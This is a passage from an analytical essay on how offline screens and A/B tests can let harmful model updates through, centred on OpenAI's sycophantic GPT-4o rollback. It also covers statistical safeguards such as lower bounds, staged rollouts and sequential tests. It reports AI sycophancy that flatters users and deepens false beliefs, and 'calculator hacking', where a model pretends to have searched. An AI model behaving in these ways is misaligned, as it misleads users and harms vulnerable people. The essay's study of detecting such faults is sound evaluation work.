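A later experiment shows how preference and harm can rise together. *AI 아첨이란 무엇인가* ("What is AI sycophancy?") (Lee, 2026) describes Stanford University research with 2,405 participants. After one conversation with a sycophantic AI, people were more convinced that they were right and less willing to apologise or make up with the other person. In one exploratory measure, the share who apologised or admitted fault fell from 75% to 50%. Yet people trusted the sycophantic AI more and were more inclined to use it again. The sycophantic AI would have won an A/B test that measured only preference and return visits.

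OpenAI's decision rule was the remaining cause. Some testers were uneasy, but the company launched the model because its offline scores and A/B results were good. The two accounts differ on how clear the testers' warning was. OpenAI says that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy in hands-on testing, although some testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. Three employees told the Times that Model Behavior had set up a Slack channel to discuss HH's sycophancy. Both could be true if that discussion never reached the formal review. OpenAI mainly needed a way to measure the problem if testers felt only a vague unease, or a rule that let testers stop the launch if they had already named the problem.

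Measuring sycophancy doesn't guarantee that a company will act on the result. In November 2025 xAI gave early builds of its chatbot model Grok 4.1 to a growing share of its users for two weeks. In blind comparisons on live traffic, the new model was preferred 64.78% of the time, and xAI went on to release it. Gizmodo reported that, according to xAI's documentation, the model's two versions had sycophancy scores of 0.19 and 0.23, roughly triple the previous model's 0.07 (lower is better). xAI may have considered the new level acceptable, but it sent Gizmodo only an automatic reply.

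### A fault in both arms

OpenAI restored a version from late March called GG, which Hill and Valentino-DeVries report was also sycophantic. Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had written that "the last couple of" updates made ChatGPT too sycophantic, and GG was one of them. OpenAI kept it because going back further would have lost improvements in maths, science and coding. OpenAI's account describes GG as more balanced, which is compatible with the Times report if GG was better than HH but still too agreeable.

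An A/B test measures the difference between a candidate and the current policy, so a fault that both share cancels out. Suppose the candidate would be worth 10 and the current policy 9 without flattery, and flattery lowers both values by 3. The true values are then 7 and 6, and the test shows a gain of 1, the same as it would without flattery. Even a perfect measure of sycophancy would have shown only how much more sycophantic HH was than GG, so a new version as sycophantic as GG would have passed a guardrail that only blocks increases in sycophancy.

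Repeated A/B tests can also miss a slow decline. If each of ten successive updates makes sycophantic replies 5% more common, and each test is too small to detect a 5% change, such replies end up 63% more common without any test detecting the increase. To notice this, a company needs a fixed limit on how often the behaviour may occur, or a comparison with a much older version.

### How a few hidden faults change the odds

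In the odds-chain example, with 20 good and 180 bad candidates, about 4% of deployments were bad, assuming that the two stages make their errors independently.

Suppose that five of the 180 bad candidates have a fault that neither stage can detect, so they pass the screen 70% of the time and the A/B test 80% of the time, as good candidates do. On average, 5 × 0.7 × 0.8 = 2.8 of them reach all users. The other 175 bad candidates still pass at the old rates of 10% and 2.5%, adding about 175 × 0.1 × 0.025 = 0.44 bad deployments. The number of good deployments is still 11.2, so about 22% of deployments are now bad.

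| Bad candidates with a hidden fault | Good deployments | Bad deployments | Share bad |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 11.2 | 0.45 | 4% |
| 1 | 11.2 | 1.0 | 8% |
| 5 | 11.2 | 3.2 | 22% |
| 10 | 11.2 | 6.0 | 35% |

In the original example, 22% was the share of bad deployments without any screen. Five candidates out of 200 are therefore enough to cancel the benefit of screening. (The screen still removes candidates with ordinary faults. If the company dropped it as well, the share would be 34%.)

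Making either stage more accurate at what it already measures hardly helps. If the two stages together rejected all 175 of the other bad candidates, the share of deployments that are bad would fall only from 22% to 20%, because the five pass as easily as the 20 good ones. A third check that caught half of the five would reduce the share to 14%, provided it rejected no good candidates. OpenAI's testers were valuable for this reason, despite being less precise than its metrics, because they were looking at something the metrics missed.

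A company could also underestimate the danger by checking each stage separately. Across all 180 bad candidates, the screen passes about 12% and the A/B test would pass about 5%. If the company treats those errors as independent, it will forecast that 8% of deployments will be bad, when the true figure is 22%. The forecast is too low because the screen concentrates the hidden faults. They affect 3% of all bad candidates but 17% of those on the shortlist, so the A/B test passes about 15% of the bad candidates it receives.

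These numbers are invented, and nobody knows how many of OpenAI's versions shared HH's fault. The example may also be too optimistic about sycophancy, because it assumes the five candidates do only as well as good ones in the A/B test. If sycophancy raises the test's metrics, they will do better, and when a company can deploy only one candidate, one of them may win because of its fault.

### Harms that affect few users

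Some harms are serious but too rare to change an average. OpenAI's *Strengthening ChatGPT’s responses in sensitive conversations* (2025) estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT users active in a given week show possible signs of psychosis or mania in their conversations. Many of them would have had these symptoms anyway, so this figure doesn't measure how many people ChatGPT harms. An A/B test could show whether a new version makes such signs more common, but only if OpenAI measured them in both arms.

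By the usual power formula, reliably detecting a doubling from 0.07% to 0.14% takes about 34,000 users per arm. On average, about 24 people would be affected in the control arm and 48 in the other. Smaller increases and imperfect measurement both require far more users. OpenAI compares its task to screening for a rare disease, where even a very accurate test can flag more healthy people than sick ones. The last column of the table assumes a hypothetical detector that finds 80% of affected users and wrongly flags 0.5% of everyone else.

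| Change in a harm that normally affects 0.07% of users | Users per arm with perfect detection | Users per arm with the imperfect detector |
|---|---|---|
| Doubles | 34,000 | 294,000 |
| Rises by half | 112,000 | 1.15 million |
| Rises by a tenth | 2.35 million | 28 million |

About nine in ten users this detector flags in the control arm would be false alarms, and these hide most of the difference between the arms. Experts are also an imperfect standard, since the clinicians who rated ChatGPT's responses for OpenAI agreed with each other 71% to 77% of the time on whether a response was acceptable.

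A small company may not have 34,000 users to put in each arm. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users in April 2025, so each arm would have needed less than 0.01% of them. If the rate had doubled after a full release, another 350,000 people a week would have shown these signs. A company of this size has enough users to detect a doubling, so the main obstacle is a lack of measurement.

Seeing no cases in a test is also weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a harm affects a share p of users, the chance that none of n users is affected is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives a 95% upper confidence limit on p of about 3/n. If none of 20,000 users suffers a harm, the true rate could still be 0.015%, or 75,000 people out of 500 million. Ruling out a rate above one in a million takes about three million users without a case. If the company notices only half of the cases, the limit doubles to 6/n.

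### Harms that take months

OpenAI said in its first statement on the rollback, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, that it had focused too much on short-term feedback and had not fully accounted for how people's interactions with ChatGPT change over time. Months of flattering responses could encourage a false belief or make someone neglect their friends, even if a single one is pleasant.

Suppose a new version eventually causes an extra 0.07% of users to suffer a harm, doubling the usual rate, and the harm takes an average of 60 days to appear. If the delays follow an exponential distribution, about 21% of the extra cases will appear during a two-week test. Detecting the increase would then take about 570,000 users per arm, instead of the 34,000 needed if all the extra cases appeared during the test. If the harm always takes at least a month to appear, none of the extra cases will appear during the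 test, however many users take part.

The evidence on long-term effects is still limited. Hill and Valentino-DeVries describe a month-long study by OpenAI and the Massachusetts Institute of Technology in which 981 people used ChatGPT daily. The heaviest users had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. Heavy use may have caused the problems, or people who were already struggling may have used ChatGPT more. Either way, these users will be among the best results in a test where daily return counts as a success.

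### What the laboratories changed

After the rollback, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its release process and to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a launch, even when the A/B results look good. It also planned to improve its A/B tests, give hands-on testing more weight, add an optional early-testing phase for some releases, and note the known limitations of each update.

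OpenAI reported results from the sycophancy tests with its next major model. The *GPT-5 System Card* (August 2025) reports an offline sycophancy score of 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model, compared with 0.145 for the latest GPT-4o, a fall of 64%. OpenAI also measured sycophancy in a random sample of responses from early A/B tests of GPT-5, and found it 69% less common than with GPT-4o among free users and 75% less common among paying users.

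The offline and online results agree closely, but OpenAI had used a sycophancy score as a reward in training. If the evaluations relied on a similar score, the model may partly have learned to avoid whatever the grader scores as flattery. The results also compare the model with GPT-4o, so a large improvement does not show that the remaining level of sycophancy is low.

OpenAI made GPT-5 warmer after users complained that it was too cold. Futurism's *Leave 4o Alone* quotes the company as saying that internal tests showed no rise in sycophancy compared with the previous GPT-5 personality. OpenAI was now checking even a small change of tone for sycophancy, which it had missed in April.

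GPT-5's good sycophancy score did not mean that it handled related problems well. In October 2025, OpenAI tested two versions of the model on more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health. According to its automated grader, the August version behaved as OpenAI wanted 27% of the time and the updated version 92% of the time. These conversations were much harder than normal use, so the results do not show that the August version usually responded badly. OpenAI then added emotional reliance and mental health emergencies to its standard tests for new models and published results on new evaluation sets for both.

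By 2026 OpenAI was also replaying real conversations as an offline screen. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues take a random sample of recent conversations and cut each one off after a user message. The candidate model then writes the next response, and another model grades it for known problems. An automated audit also looks for new kinds of bad behaviour. After release, they repeat the measurements on live traffic to see how accurate the forecasts were.

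They tested the method on about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. For comparable types of banned content whose frequency changed by at least half, it correctly predicted the direction of the change in 12 of 13 cases. OpenAI's usual test, a set of difficult prompts chosen because they had caused trouble before, was right in 7 of 13, little better than chance. How a model handles the hardest cases is apparently a poor predictor of how often it will misbehave in ordinary use.

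Forecasting the exact rate was harder. For GPT-5.4, the method was no better overall than assuming that every problem would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. Its largest error was for *calculator hacking*, where the model does arithmetic in its web browser but acts as if it had searched for information. Williams and colleagues predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 responses, but the actual rate was 35.2. They attribute most of their largest errors to differences between the simulated and real systems, which better engineering could reduce.

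This screen still misses some of the same harms as a short A/B test. It generates one response at a time, so it can't show how a new model gradually changes a user's behaviour. In early experiments, simulating several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts. The screen also misses very rare failures. A sample of one million conversations has only about a 10% chance of including a failure that occurs once in 10 million. Even so, Williams and colleagues say that OpenAI has already used the results to find gaps in its other tests and inform release decisions.

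OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026) reports that nearly 200 early-access partners gave feedback before the release. This resembles the early-testing phase that OpenAI promised, but partners who test the model for work may not use it as a lonely teenager would.

An A/B test that reports only the overall rate of sycophancy could miss a large increase in a small category of conversations, such as those about relationships or spirituality. In a passage quoted by Willison in May 2026, Anthropic reported sycophancy in 9% of conversations in which people asked its chatbot Claude for personal guidance, but in 25% of those about relationships and 38% of those about spirituality.

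OpenAI is still under commercial pressure to rely on the metrics that misled it. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that in October 2025 the head of ChatGPT told employees that the safer model was not connecting with users. The message linked to a goal of raising daily users by 5% by the end of the year. In December, Altman asked for "better use of user signals" to improve ChatGPT. Schechner and colleagues report that he believed the company had dealt with the worst effects of that approach. Outsiders can check whether OpenAI publishes sycophancy scores, but its promise to block launches on testers' advice is much harder to check, because a model that never launches usually leaves no public record.

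### What only live use can reveal

OpenAI also argues that no set of tests will catch everything and that real use helps it find subtle problems. How people use a product can change after its designers have chosen their tests. OpenAI says that by 2025 people were asking ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than they had a year earlier. HH had passed an A/B test, and its average ratings gave OpenAI no examples of sycophantic replies. Public release revealed the sycophancy within days, probably because many more people were using HH and could post its most absurd replies online, where others recognised the same behaviour.

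But HH is a weak example of a problem nobody could have anticipated, since OpenAI's rules already prohibited sycophancy. Calculator hacking is a better example, because it was a new kind of misbehaviour that appeared with GPT-5.1. Williams and colleagues found in a retrospective test that their audit would have detected even this before release. That result covers only one fairly common behaviour, so it doesn't show that the audit would find most unanticipated problems.

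Live use also reveals a problem only if somebody is looking for it. In March 2025, a month before HH, Altman and other OpenAI leaders received a wave of strange emails from people who believed that ChatGPT understood them as nobody else had or was revealing the secrets of the universe. At the time, OpenAI's investigators were looking for fraud, foreign influence operations and child exploitation material, but were not yet searching conversations for signs of psychological distress. HH lasted only a few days because its flattery was obvious enough for users to mock. GG was less blatant, and OpenAI did not replace GPT-4o as the default model until August.

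Releasing a version to everyone at once makes slow harms harder to identify, because no control group remains. If signs of psychosis become more common over the following months, the company can't easily tell whether the new version is responsible or something else is, such as a change in who uses the product. A staged rollout keeps a control group for longer and limits how many people a hidden fault can affect.

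## How can the shortlist and the online test be designed to lower the risk?

An organisation can reduce its risk at every step between the offline scores and the final launch, but most remedies that reduce one of the three losses increase another. For example, a more cautious screen protects the users in the test but drops more winners.

### Ranking by a lower bound

A screen can rank candidates by a *lower confidence bound* on their true performance instead of by their offline scores. A 95% lower confidence bound is below the true value in at least 95% of possible logs. If an offline score's error follows a bell curve, the bound is the score minus 1.645 standard errors.

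Suppose the shop's log has little evidence about rule 88 and a lot about rule 41:

| Rule | Offline score | Standard error | Lower bound | True value |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 88 | 4.90 | 0.80 | 3.58 | 3.00 |
| 41 | 4.60 | 0.15 | 4.35 | 4.20 |

Rule 88 ranks first by score, but rule 41 ranks first by bound. Both bounds are above the true values because, in this invented example, the screen overrated both rules by more than chance usually would. Dropping rule 88 from the shortlist would spare 20,000 visitors the worst rule in the test.

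Ranking by lower bounds also means missing more winners. Rule 17, the best of the 200, scored 3.80. If its standard error were also 0.80, its lower bound would be 2.48, and it would fall even further down the list. Lower bounds favour candidates that resemble the current policy, because the log has the most evidence about them, but such candidates are seldom large improvements.

Importance sampling makes such bounds hard to calculate, because one logged visit can have an enormous weight. Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh (2015), in *High Confidence Off-Policy Evaluation*, solved this by capping each weighted reward at a limit c. Capping can only lower the average, so a lower bound on the capped average is also a lower bound on J. With a single cap, their bound simplifies to

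J ≥ Ȳ − s√(2 ln(2/δ) / n) − 7c ln(2/δ) / (3(n − 1)),

where Ȳ and s are the mean and standard deviation of the capped values, n is the number of logged runs and δ is the allowed chance of error. They set aside a twentieth of the log to choose c and calculated the bound on the rest.

On a simulated task of driving a car up a hill, 100,000 logged runs gave an estimate of 0.191 and a 95% lower bound of 0.154. An older formula gave a lower bound of −5,831,000 for the same data, although the true value had to lie between 0 and 1. That formula depends on the largest weighted reward that could occur, about 2.5 billion, while the largest in the log was about 316.

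Thomas and colleagues also tested the method on an advertising simulator built from a large company's website records. The new policy's true value was 0.086 clicks per visitor and the old one's was 0.0765, a gain of about 12%. The method needed data from two million logged visitors to show with 95% confidence that the new policy was better, and its lower bound on the new policy's value was then only 0.077. Five million visitors raised the bound to 0.0803.

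Rule 41 is only 5% better than the shop's current policy. The noise in the bound shrinks roughly with the square root of the log's size, so proving a 5% gain on the same website would take about six times as many visitors. A team with a mature product would therefore test almost nothing if it tested only candidates with a proven offline gain. The bounds are more practical for ranking candidates, or for rejecting those that might be far worse than the current policy.

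The 95% confidence also applies to each candidate separately. Among 200 candidates, up to ten bounds could be too high, and those candidates tend to rank near the top. To have 95% confidence in all 200 bounds at once, the shop would set δ to 0.05/200, which raises the multiple of the standard error in the formula from 2.7 to 4.2.

*Bootstrapping with Models* (2016) gives up the strict guarantee to need less data. A *bootstrap* redraws the log at random many times, calculates an estimate from each redrawn log, and uses the spread of the estimates to set the bound. The paper's method calculates these estimates with models of how the environment responds to each action.

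A bootstrap can't account for actions missing from the log, such as the rare playlist in the earlier example. The playlist is missing from 37% of logs, and the normalised estimate is then 0.20. Bootstrapping that estimate would give a lower bound of about 0.18, even if listeners disliked the playlist and the new policy was worth only 0.125. The bound from Thomas and colleagues would be below 0.10, because they don't normalise, so a missing action adds nothing to the estimate. Neither kind of bound allows for confounded logs or changes in users' tastes.

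### Floors that no score can offset

A single overall score lets a strength in one area make up for a danger in another. Suppose a company scores chatbots out of 100 for usefulness and for safety, then gives usefulness 90% of the weight. A chatbot with scores of 95 and 40 gets 89.5 overall, beating a safer one with scores of 85 and 98, which gets 86.3. If the company requires a safety score of at least 90 before it compares anything else, the first chatbot is ruled out, however useful it is.

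In *High Confidence Policy Improvement*, Thomas, Theocharous and Ghavamzadeh describe a training method that limits the probability of returning a policy whose value is below a minimum. The user sets both the minimum and the probability limit. A method with this guarantee must be able to return no policy when there isn't enough evidence. Thomas and colleagues tested their method on two small simulated problems and on a digital marketing application with real data.

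Their floor applies to the average reward, so it would not stop a policy that does well on average by harming a few people. Stopping such a policy requires a separate floor for each serious harm and a cautious reading of the evidence, because a candidate that fails none of 1,000 safety prompts could still have a true failure rate of three in a thousand.

Floors reduce harm during the test, and they prevent false winners when the company measures what is wrong with them. But each floor also rejects some acceptable candidates by mistake. If ten independent floors each wrongly reject 5% of acceptable candidates, about 40% of those candidates never reach the test. Floors therefore suit harms that the organisation would not accept in exchange for any gain, which rarely include a small drop in clicks.

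### Choosing varied candidates

The top five candidates on a shortlist are often near-copies of one idea, because a screen that overrates one of them overrates them all. Testing all five then provides little more information than testing one.

Suppose five candidates have the same average quality and a correlation of ρ between their true values. On average, the best of the five is 1.16 × √(1 − ρ) standard deviations above that average, and the worst is the same distance below it. This distance is 1.16 standard deviations for unrelated candidates but only 0.37 for near-copies with a correlation of 0.9. A varied shortlist therefore makes a missed winner less likely, but it makes it more likely that someone gets a very bad policy.

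The shop could measure variety without new visitors by running two rules on the same logged searches and counting how often they put different products first. After picking the rule with the best lower bound, it would add the next-best rule that differs from those already chosen on, say, at least 20% of searches.

There is no direct evidence that a shortlist chosen this way leads to better deployments, but Sudijono and colleagues give some indirect support. In their model of Netflix's tests, a wider spread in the quality of ideas increases the total gain even if average quality stays the same, because the company ships the good ideas and drops the bad ones. Their total leaves out the harm done during the tests.

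### Deciding after each result what to test next

An ordinary A/B test fixes the shortlist and the traffic in advance. Active selection starts with a small trial of one candidate, updates its estimates and then decides what to try next. *Active Offline Policy Selection* (Konyushkova, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduced a version that uses offline scores as starting evidence instead of as a cut-off.

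Their method treats the offline score as one noisy measurement of a policy's value and each online trial as another. If no similar policy has any results yet, the combined estimate is

(e/σₑ² + N r̄/σᵣ²) / (1/σₑ² + N/σᵣ²),

where e is the offline score, σₑ is its standard error, r̄ is the average reward in N online trials and σᵣ is the standard deviation of a single trial. The method then tries the policy with the highest value of

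estimate + √β × uncertainty,

where β controls how much it favours policies it knows little about.

In the shop, with √β = 2 and the standard errors assumed above, rule 88 starts with a score of 4.90 + 1.60 = 6.50 and is tested first. Suppose 5,000 visitors try it and make 3.0 purchases per 100 visitors. The estimate falls to 3.20 and the uncertainty to 0.26, so the rule now scores 3.73, below rule 41's 4.90. The shop then moves on to another rule, having lost about 50 purchases to rule 88 instead of the 200 lost in the original test.

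Rule 17 starts at 3.80 + 1.60 = 5.40, so it would also get a trial before rule 41. This method could have found the winner that the ordinary screen missed, but it would also give trials to many other poorly understood rules, most of which would be bad. Active selection raises a candidate's score for uncertainty, while a lower bound reduces it. An organisation can reasonably use lower bounds to exclude candidates that might be dangerous and active selection to explore the rest.

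The method also uses each policy's result to update the estimates for policies that behave similarly. Konyushkova and colleagues measured similarity by how close two policies' actions were in the same logged situations.

The tests covered nine simulated control tasks, four simulated robot-arm tasks and three Atari games, with 50 to 200 candidate policies each and a budget of around 100 runs. The method soon chose better policies than those picked by offline scores alone. On the robot-arm tasks, it cut regret by more than half within 100 runs. Splitting the runs equally and ignoring the offline scores did worse than using those scores alone, because single runs were very noisy. Sharing results between similar policies helped in 11 of 12 comparisons. When the number of candidates rose from 25 to 200, the equal split did much worse, while the method's performance hardly changed because the extra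 candidates mostly resembled the earlier ones.

With 50 runs, the active method always improved on the offline scores it started from. But some kinds of score were so poor that the method would have done better without them, and a few tended to rank the policies backwards. On a real robot that stacks objects, the offline scores were already very good, and the active method beat them after fewer than 200 evaluations, though results varied widely between repeats.

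Konyushkova and colleagues did not try to limit harm during the search. They assume that a safety controller in the hardware would stop a dangerous policy, which would then earn a low reward and be unlikely to be tried again. For a website or chatbot, someone would have to build such a controller.

A shop would also have to wait weeks for its results, until it knows which purchases customers will keep. It could update its estimates in batches, as Meta did with its emails. It would need to compare each rule with control visitors from the same days. Otherwise, a rule that got most of its visitors just before Christmas would look better than it is.

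### Training candidates during the test

Online interactions can also be used to improve a policy through *fine-tuning*, which continues its training on the new data. This leaves fewer interactions for comparing candidates. Bozkurt and colleagues studied how to divide a fixed interaction budget between fine-tuning and comparison.

In the first version, the offline scores set the order of the first trials. Each round trained one policy for 10,000 steps and used another 10,000 to measure the result. A forecasting model then estimated how good the policy might become with the remaining steps, and the next round trained the policy with the most promising forecast. The 160,000 steps allowed only eight rounds, so at least half of the 16 candidates were never tried.

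This approach averaged 85.0% of the best result possible with any choice of candidate and training. Measuring all the candidates equally and deploying the best without further training averaged 78.5%. Using the whole budget to train the candidate with the best offline score averaged 36.7%, because that candidate was often a poor choice and sometimes got worse with training.

The team's later version, described in *Active Offline-to-Online Reinforcement Learning* (Bozkurt, Zhang and Motai, 2026), no longer uses offline scores because they can be very inaccurate. It trains and measures every candidate once, fits a straight line to each one's recent results, and forecasts a few rounds ahead. The next round goes to the candidate most likely, according to its forecast, to beat the best result so far.

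| Approach | Average score, 750,000 steps | Average score, 1 million steps |
|---|---|---|
| Deploy the best candidate without fine-tuning | 28.9% | 28.6% |
| Fine-tune all 16 equally | 60.8% | 63.1% |
| Fine-tune one at random | 63.2% | 64.3% |
| Choose actively | 76.6% | 82.3% |

These figures are averages over nine kinds of simulated task. The method did worst where policies show no improvement for a long time and then improve suddenly, because it kept switching between candidates while none was improving. On one dataset for a four-legged robot, with the smaller budget, it scored 37.9%, compared with 46.0% for fine-tuning a random candidate.

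The two versions used different tasks and budgets, so their scores don't show whether dropping the offline estimates helped. Without those estimates, every candidate gets a trial, including any that a screen would have rejected as dangerous. This does little harm in a simulator, but a company testing on real users would need to apply its safety floors first.

Bozkurt and colleagues also show why it can be best to take risks early. In one of their examples, there are three attempts and only the best result counts. A safe option gives 1 point 90% of the time and otherwise nothing. A risky option gives 3 points 10% of the time, 2 points 10% of the time and otherwise nothing. The risky option is the best first choice, although it is worth less on average, because two attempts remain to try the safe one. If each attempt served real users, the first group would bear the risk for the benefit of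 later groups.

Fine-tuning also leaves a company with a different policy from the one it screened, so the company needs to run the offline checks and apply the safety floors again.

### Dividing the traffic

Visitors outside the shop's test already get the current policy, so the shop can enlarge its control group without exposing anyone else to a new rule. If it randomly assigned 200,000 visitors to the control instead of 20,000, the smallest gain it could reliably detect would fall from 0.55 to 0.41 kept purchases per 100 visitors. False winners would also be rarer, because a control result as low as 3.85, which made every rule in the original test look too good, would become very unlikely.

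Dividing traffic between separate experiments involves a real trade-off. *Minimizing Type 2 Errors in an Experiment-Rich Regime via Optimal Resource Allocation* derives a rule that gives each experiment users in proportion to

(σᵢ / Δᵢ)²,

where σᵢ is the noise in experiment i and Δᵢ is the smallest gain worth detecting. This gives every experiment the same chance of missing a gain of that size. If three equally noisy experiments look for gains of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.4 points, they get about 76%, 19% and 5% of the users.

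The paper compares this with a common rule based only on the noise. In simulations with 50 experiments and 80,000 users, the experiment most likely to miss its target gain did so about 10% of the time under the new rule and nearly 75% under the common one. But the common rule is designed to give precise estimates, so it was likely to do worse in a comparison based on missed gains.

Noise estimates usually have to come from a small pilot study, and they are too low more than half the time. The paper therefore recommends inflating these estimates before dividing the users.

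This rule assigns most users to the experiments with the smallest target gains, where missing a winner loses the least gain. Sudijono and colleagues instead maximise the total gain, and readily accept missing small improvements. When they divided 250 million users among three Netflix programmes, the optimal split was 112, 89 and 49 million, where one more user would have added the same expected gain in each programme. The first rule makes sense if every team needs a fair chance to prove its idea, and maximising the total gain makes sense if only the company's overall result matters.

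### Setting the bar for deployment

The bar should depend on how good candidates usually are. If gains and losses count equally and launching is free, a company should deploy a candidate whenever its expected gain, after shrinkage towards the average candidate, is above zero. Suppose candidates' true gains have mean m and spread τ, and the test has a standard error of σ. From the result of Sudijono and colleagues, the measured gain then has to exceed

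−mσ / τ²

standard errors. The table applies this to a mature product in which only 10% of candidates beat the current policy, so that m = −1.28τ.

| Test error compared with the spread of true gains | Gain needed, in standard errors | One-sided p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Half as large | 0.64 | 0.26 |
| Equal | 1.28 | 0.10 |
| Twice as large | 2.56 | 0.005 |

A small test therefore needs a much stricter threshold than a large one when most candidates are bad. Using the same threshold for both, as is usual, rejects useful candidates after large tests and accepts too many bad ones after small tests. In some of the cases that Sudijono and colleagues calculated for Netflix, requiring a p-value below 0.05 lost nearly 80% of the possible gain.

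A less strict significance threshold means fewer missed improvements but more false winners, most of them only slightly harmful. Launch costs are a good reason to make the threshold stricter. For one Netflix programme, the usual threshold of 0.05 would be right if launching an idea cost about as much as a year's work by several engineers, which is realistic for some ideas but not for most small changes.

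### Getting more from the same A/B data

When two policies would do the same thing in a given situation, the user's response says nothing about which policy is better. An ordinary A/B comparison still includes that response, and with it the noise. Konishi removes much of this noise with a method from off-policy evaluation, which multiplies each reward in both groups by

(π_A − π_B) / (π_A + π_B),

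where π_A and π_B are the probabilities that policies A and B would have taken the recorded action. The estimated advantage of A is the average of these products in group A plus the average in group B. An action that only A would take has a weight of 1, one that only B would take has a weight of −1, and one that both are equally likely to take has a weight of 0.

Suppose two of the shop's rules put the same products in the same order on 90% of searches. If the shop leaves those searches out of the comparison, and purchases are about as common on the rest, it needs only about a tenth as many visitors for the same precision.

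Konishi tested the method on records from the video app Kuaishou, which cover 1,411 users and 3,327 videos and show how much of each video each user watched. With these records, Konishi could simulate A/B tests in which the right answer was known. The ordinary comparison needed 350 to 400 observations to reduce wrong choices to 5%, and the new method needed 100 to 200. The method should help less when two policies rarely agree.

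Smaller tests expose fewer people to bad candidates, and more precise ones produce fewer false winners. But the method can miss harm that doesn't come from the choice of action. For example, a new ranking rule that slows down every page may drive visitors away even when it shows them the same products as the old rule, but the formula gives those visits a weight of zero. The method also can't measure effects that build up over several visits. The shop should therefore measure page speed, complaints and return visits for everyone in the test.

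### Starting with 1% of traffic

In a *staged rollout*, a company gives a new policy to a small random share of users and increases the share only if nothing goes wrong. At each stage it checks guardrail metrics, such as crashes, complaints and refunds.

Suppose a new rule at the shop has a fault that halves kept purchases, from 4 to 2 per 100 visitors. The shop has about 467,000 visitors a week and reviews its results weekly. Each stage has a control group of the same size.

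| Share of visitors who get the rule | Visitors in a week | Kept purchases lost to the fault | Smallest loss a week reliably reveals (per 100 visitors) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 4,700 | 93 | 1.14 |
| 5% | 23,300 | 467 | 0.51 |
| 25% | 116,700 | 2,333 | 0.23 |
| 50% | 233,300 | 4,667 | 0.16 |
| Everyone at once | 466,700 | 9,333 | No control group |

The 1% stage would almost certainly reveal this fault, with 93 purchases lost instead of 9,333. Smaller faults get through to later stages, where they affect more visitors but lose fewer purchases per visitor. Rule 120, which loses only 0.05 per 100, would probably get through every stage. A staged rollout therefore limits the harm from serious faults during the test but does little to stop mildly harmful false winners.

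Starting with a small share of visitors helps only because finding a problem takes time. If the shop could immediately see the effect on kept purchases and switch the rule off, a full release would reach 4,700 visitors in under two hours and lose the same 93 purchases. But customers return goods days later and staff need time to react, so the first stage should be smaller when that delay is longer.

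A shop should move to the next stage only after ruling out a serious loss, because a test can fail to detect one. Even if the new rule and the control do equally well in the 1% week, the new rule could plausibly be losing 0.67 purchases per 100 visitors, which would be over 13,000 purchases a month at full scale. A shop that won't risk losing more than 0.50 per 100 visitors should stay at 1% for another week or two.

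This caution delays good policies as well as bad ones. Too many guardrail metrics add to the delay. If 20 independent metrics each raise a false alarm 5% of the time, 64% of harmless candidates would be stopped at least once.

### Checking often without more false alarms

A team watching for harm wants to check the results every day, but an ordinary significance test is designed for only one check. If a team tests a candidate that has no effect at the 5% level, it will find a significant difference about 14% of the time with five evenly spaced checks and about 19% of the time with ten.

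A *sequential test* sets a threshold that allows for repeated looks. One simple version keeps a running ratio of how well two explanations fit the data. Suppose the candidate and control groups are the same size, and the shop is worried that the new rule doubles the rate of complaints. If the rule is harmless, each new complaint is equally likely to come from either group. If it doubles complaints, two thirds of them should come from the candidate group. The ratio starts at 1, and the shop multiplies it by

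- (2/3) / (1/2) = 4/3 for each complaint from the candidate group
- (1/3) / (1/2) = 2/3 for each complaint from the control group.

The shop stops the rollout if the ratio ever reaches 20. If the rule is harmless, the ratio's average stays at 1. By Ville's inequality, the ratio then has at most a 1 in 20 chance of ever reaching 20, even if the shop checks after every complaint for years. Eleven complaints in a row from the candidate group would be enough to stop the rollout. So would 20 from the candidate group against 6 from the control group, but 20 against 7 would not.

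If the rule doubles complaints, the ratio reaches 20 after about 53 complaints on average. With a normal rate of one complaint per 1,000 visitors, that takes nearly four weeks at the 1% stage but five or six days at 5%. If complaints rose tenfold, the rollout would stop within about two days even at 1%. A very small first stage can therefore let a moderate harm continue for a long time, although it affects few people.

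Sequential tests reduce harm during the test by ending bad trials early. However, their threshold is higher, so at any single look the shop needs stronger evidence than in an ordinary test. Stopping early for a good result is riskier, because a candidate is most likely to cross the threshold when chance has inflated its result. A sensible compromise is to stop early for harm but let promising candidates run for the planned time.

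### Confirming the winner on fresh users

The last safeguard is to test the winner against the current policy again, on users who weren't in the first test. The luck that helped the candidate win doesn't carry over, so the second result is an unbiased estimate of its gain during the second test. Unlike shrinkage, this doesn't require knowing how good candidates usually are. The company should judge the winner by the second result alone, because averaging it with the first would bring back some of the bias.

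A confirmation test is especially useful after an active search, which may have compared many candidates many times. *Minimizing Type 2 Errors* similarly separates a screening phase, which should avoid missing good ideas, from a confirmatory phase, which should measure the remaining ideas precisely.

If the shop retested rule 120 with 20,000 new visitors in each group and required a significant gain, the rule would have only about a 1% chance of passing. But rule 41, which is better, would have about a 17% chance. Raising that to 80% would take the 151,000 visitors per group calculated earlier. A small confirmation test therefore reduces false winners but increases missed winners. The shop also goes without rule 41's extra purchases while it waits.

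In the odds chain, the first test led to an average of 11.2 good and 0.45 bad deployments. A second test with the same pass rates would leave about 9.0 good and 0.01 bad ones, so the share of bad deployments would fall from 4% to about 0.1%. But the second test would do little about faults that neither stage measures, because it would not measure them either.

Lower bounds, floors, active selection and guardrails also work only on what somebody has chosen to measure. For a very large product, even the first stage of a rollout can expose many people to an unmeasured harm. At ChatGPT's size in April 2025, a 1% stage would have given the sycophantic version to about five million people, and the metrics OpenAI was using would have supported moving to the next stage.
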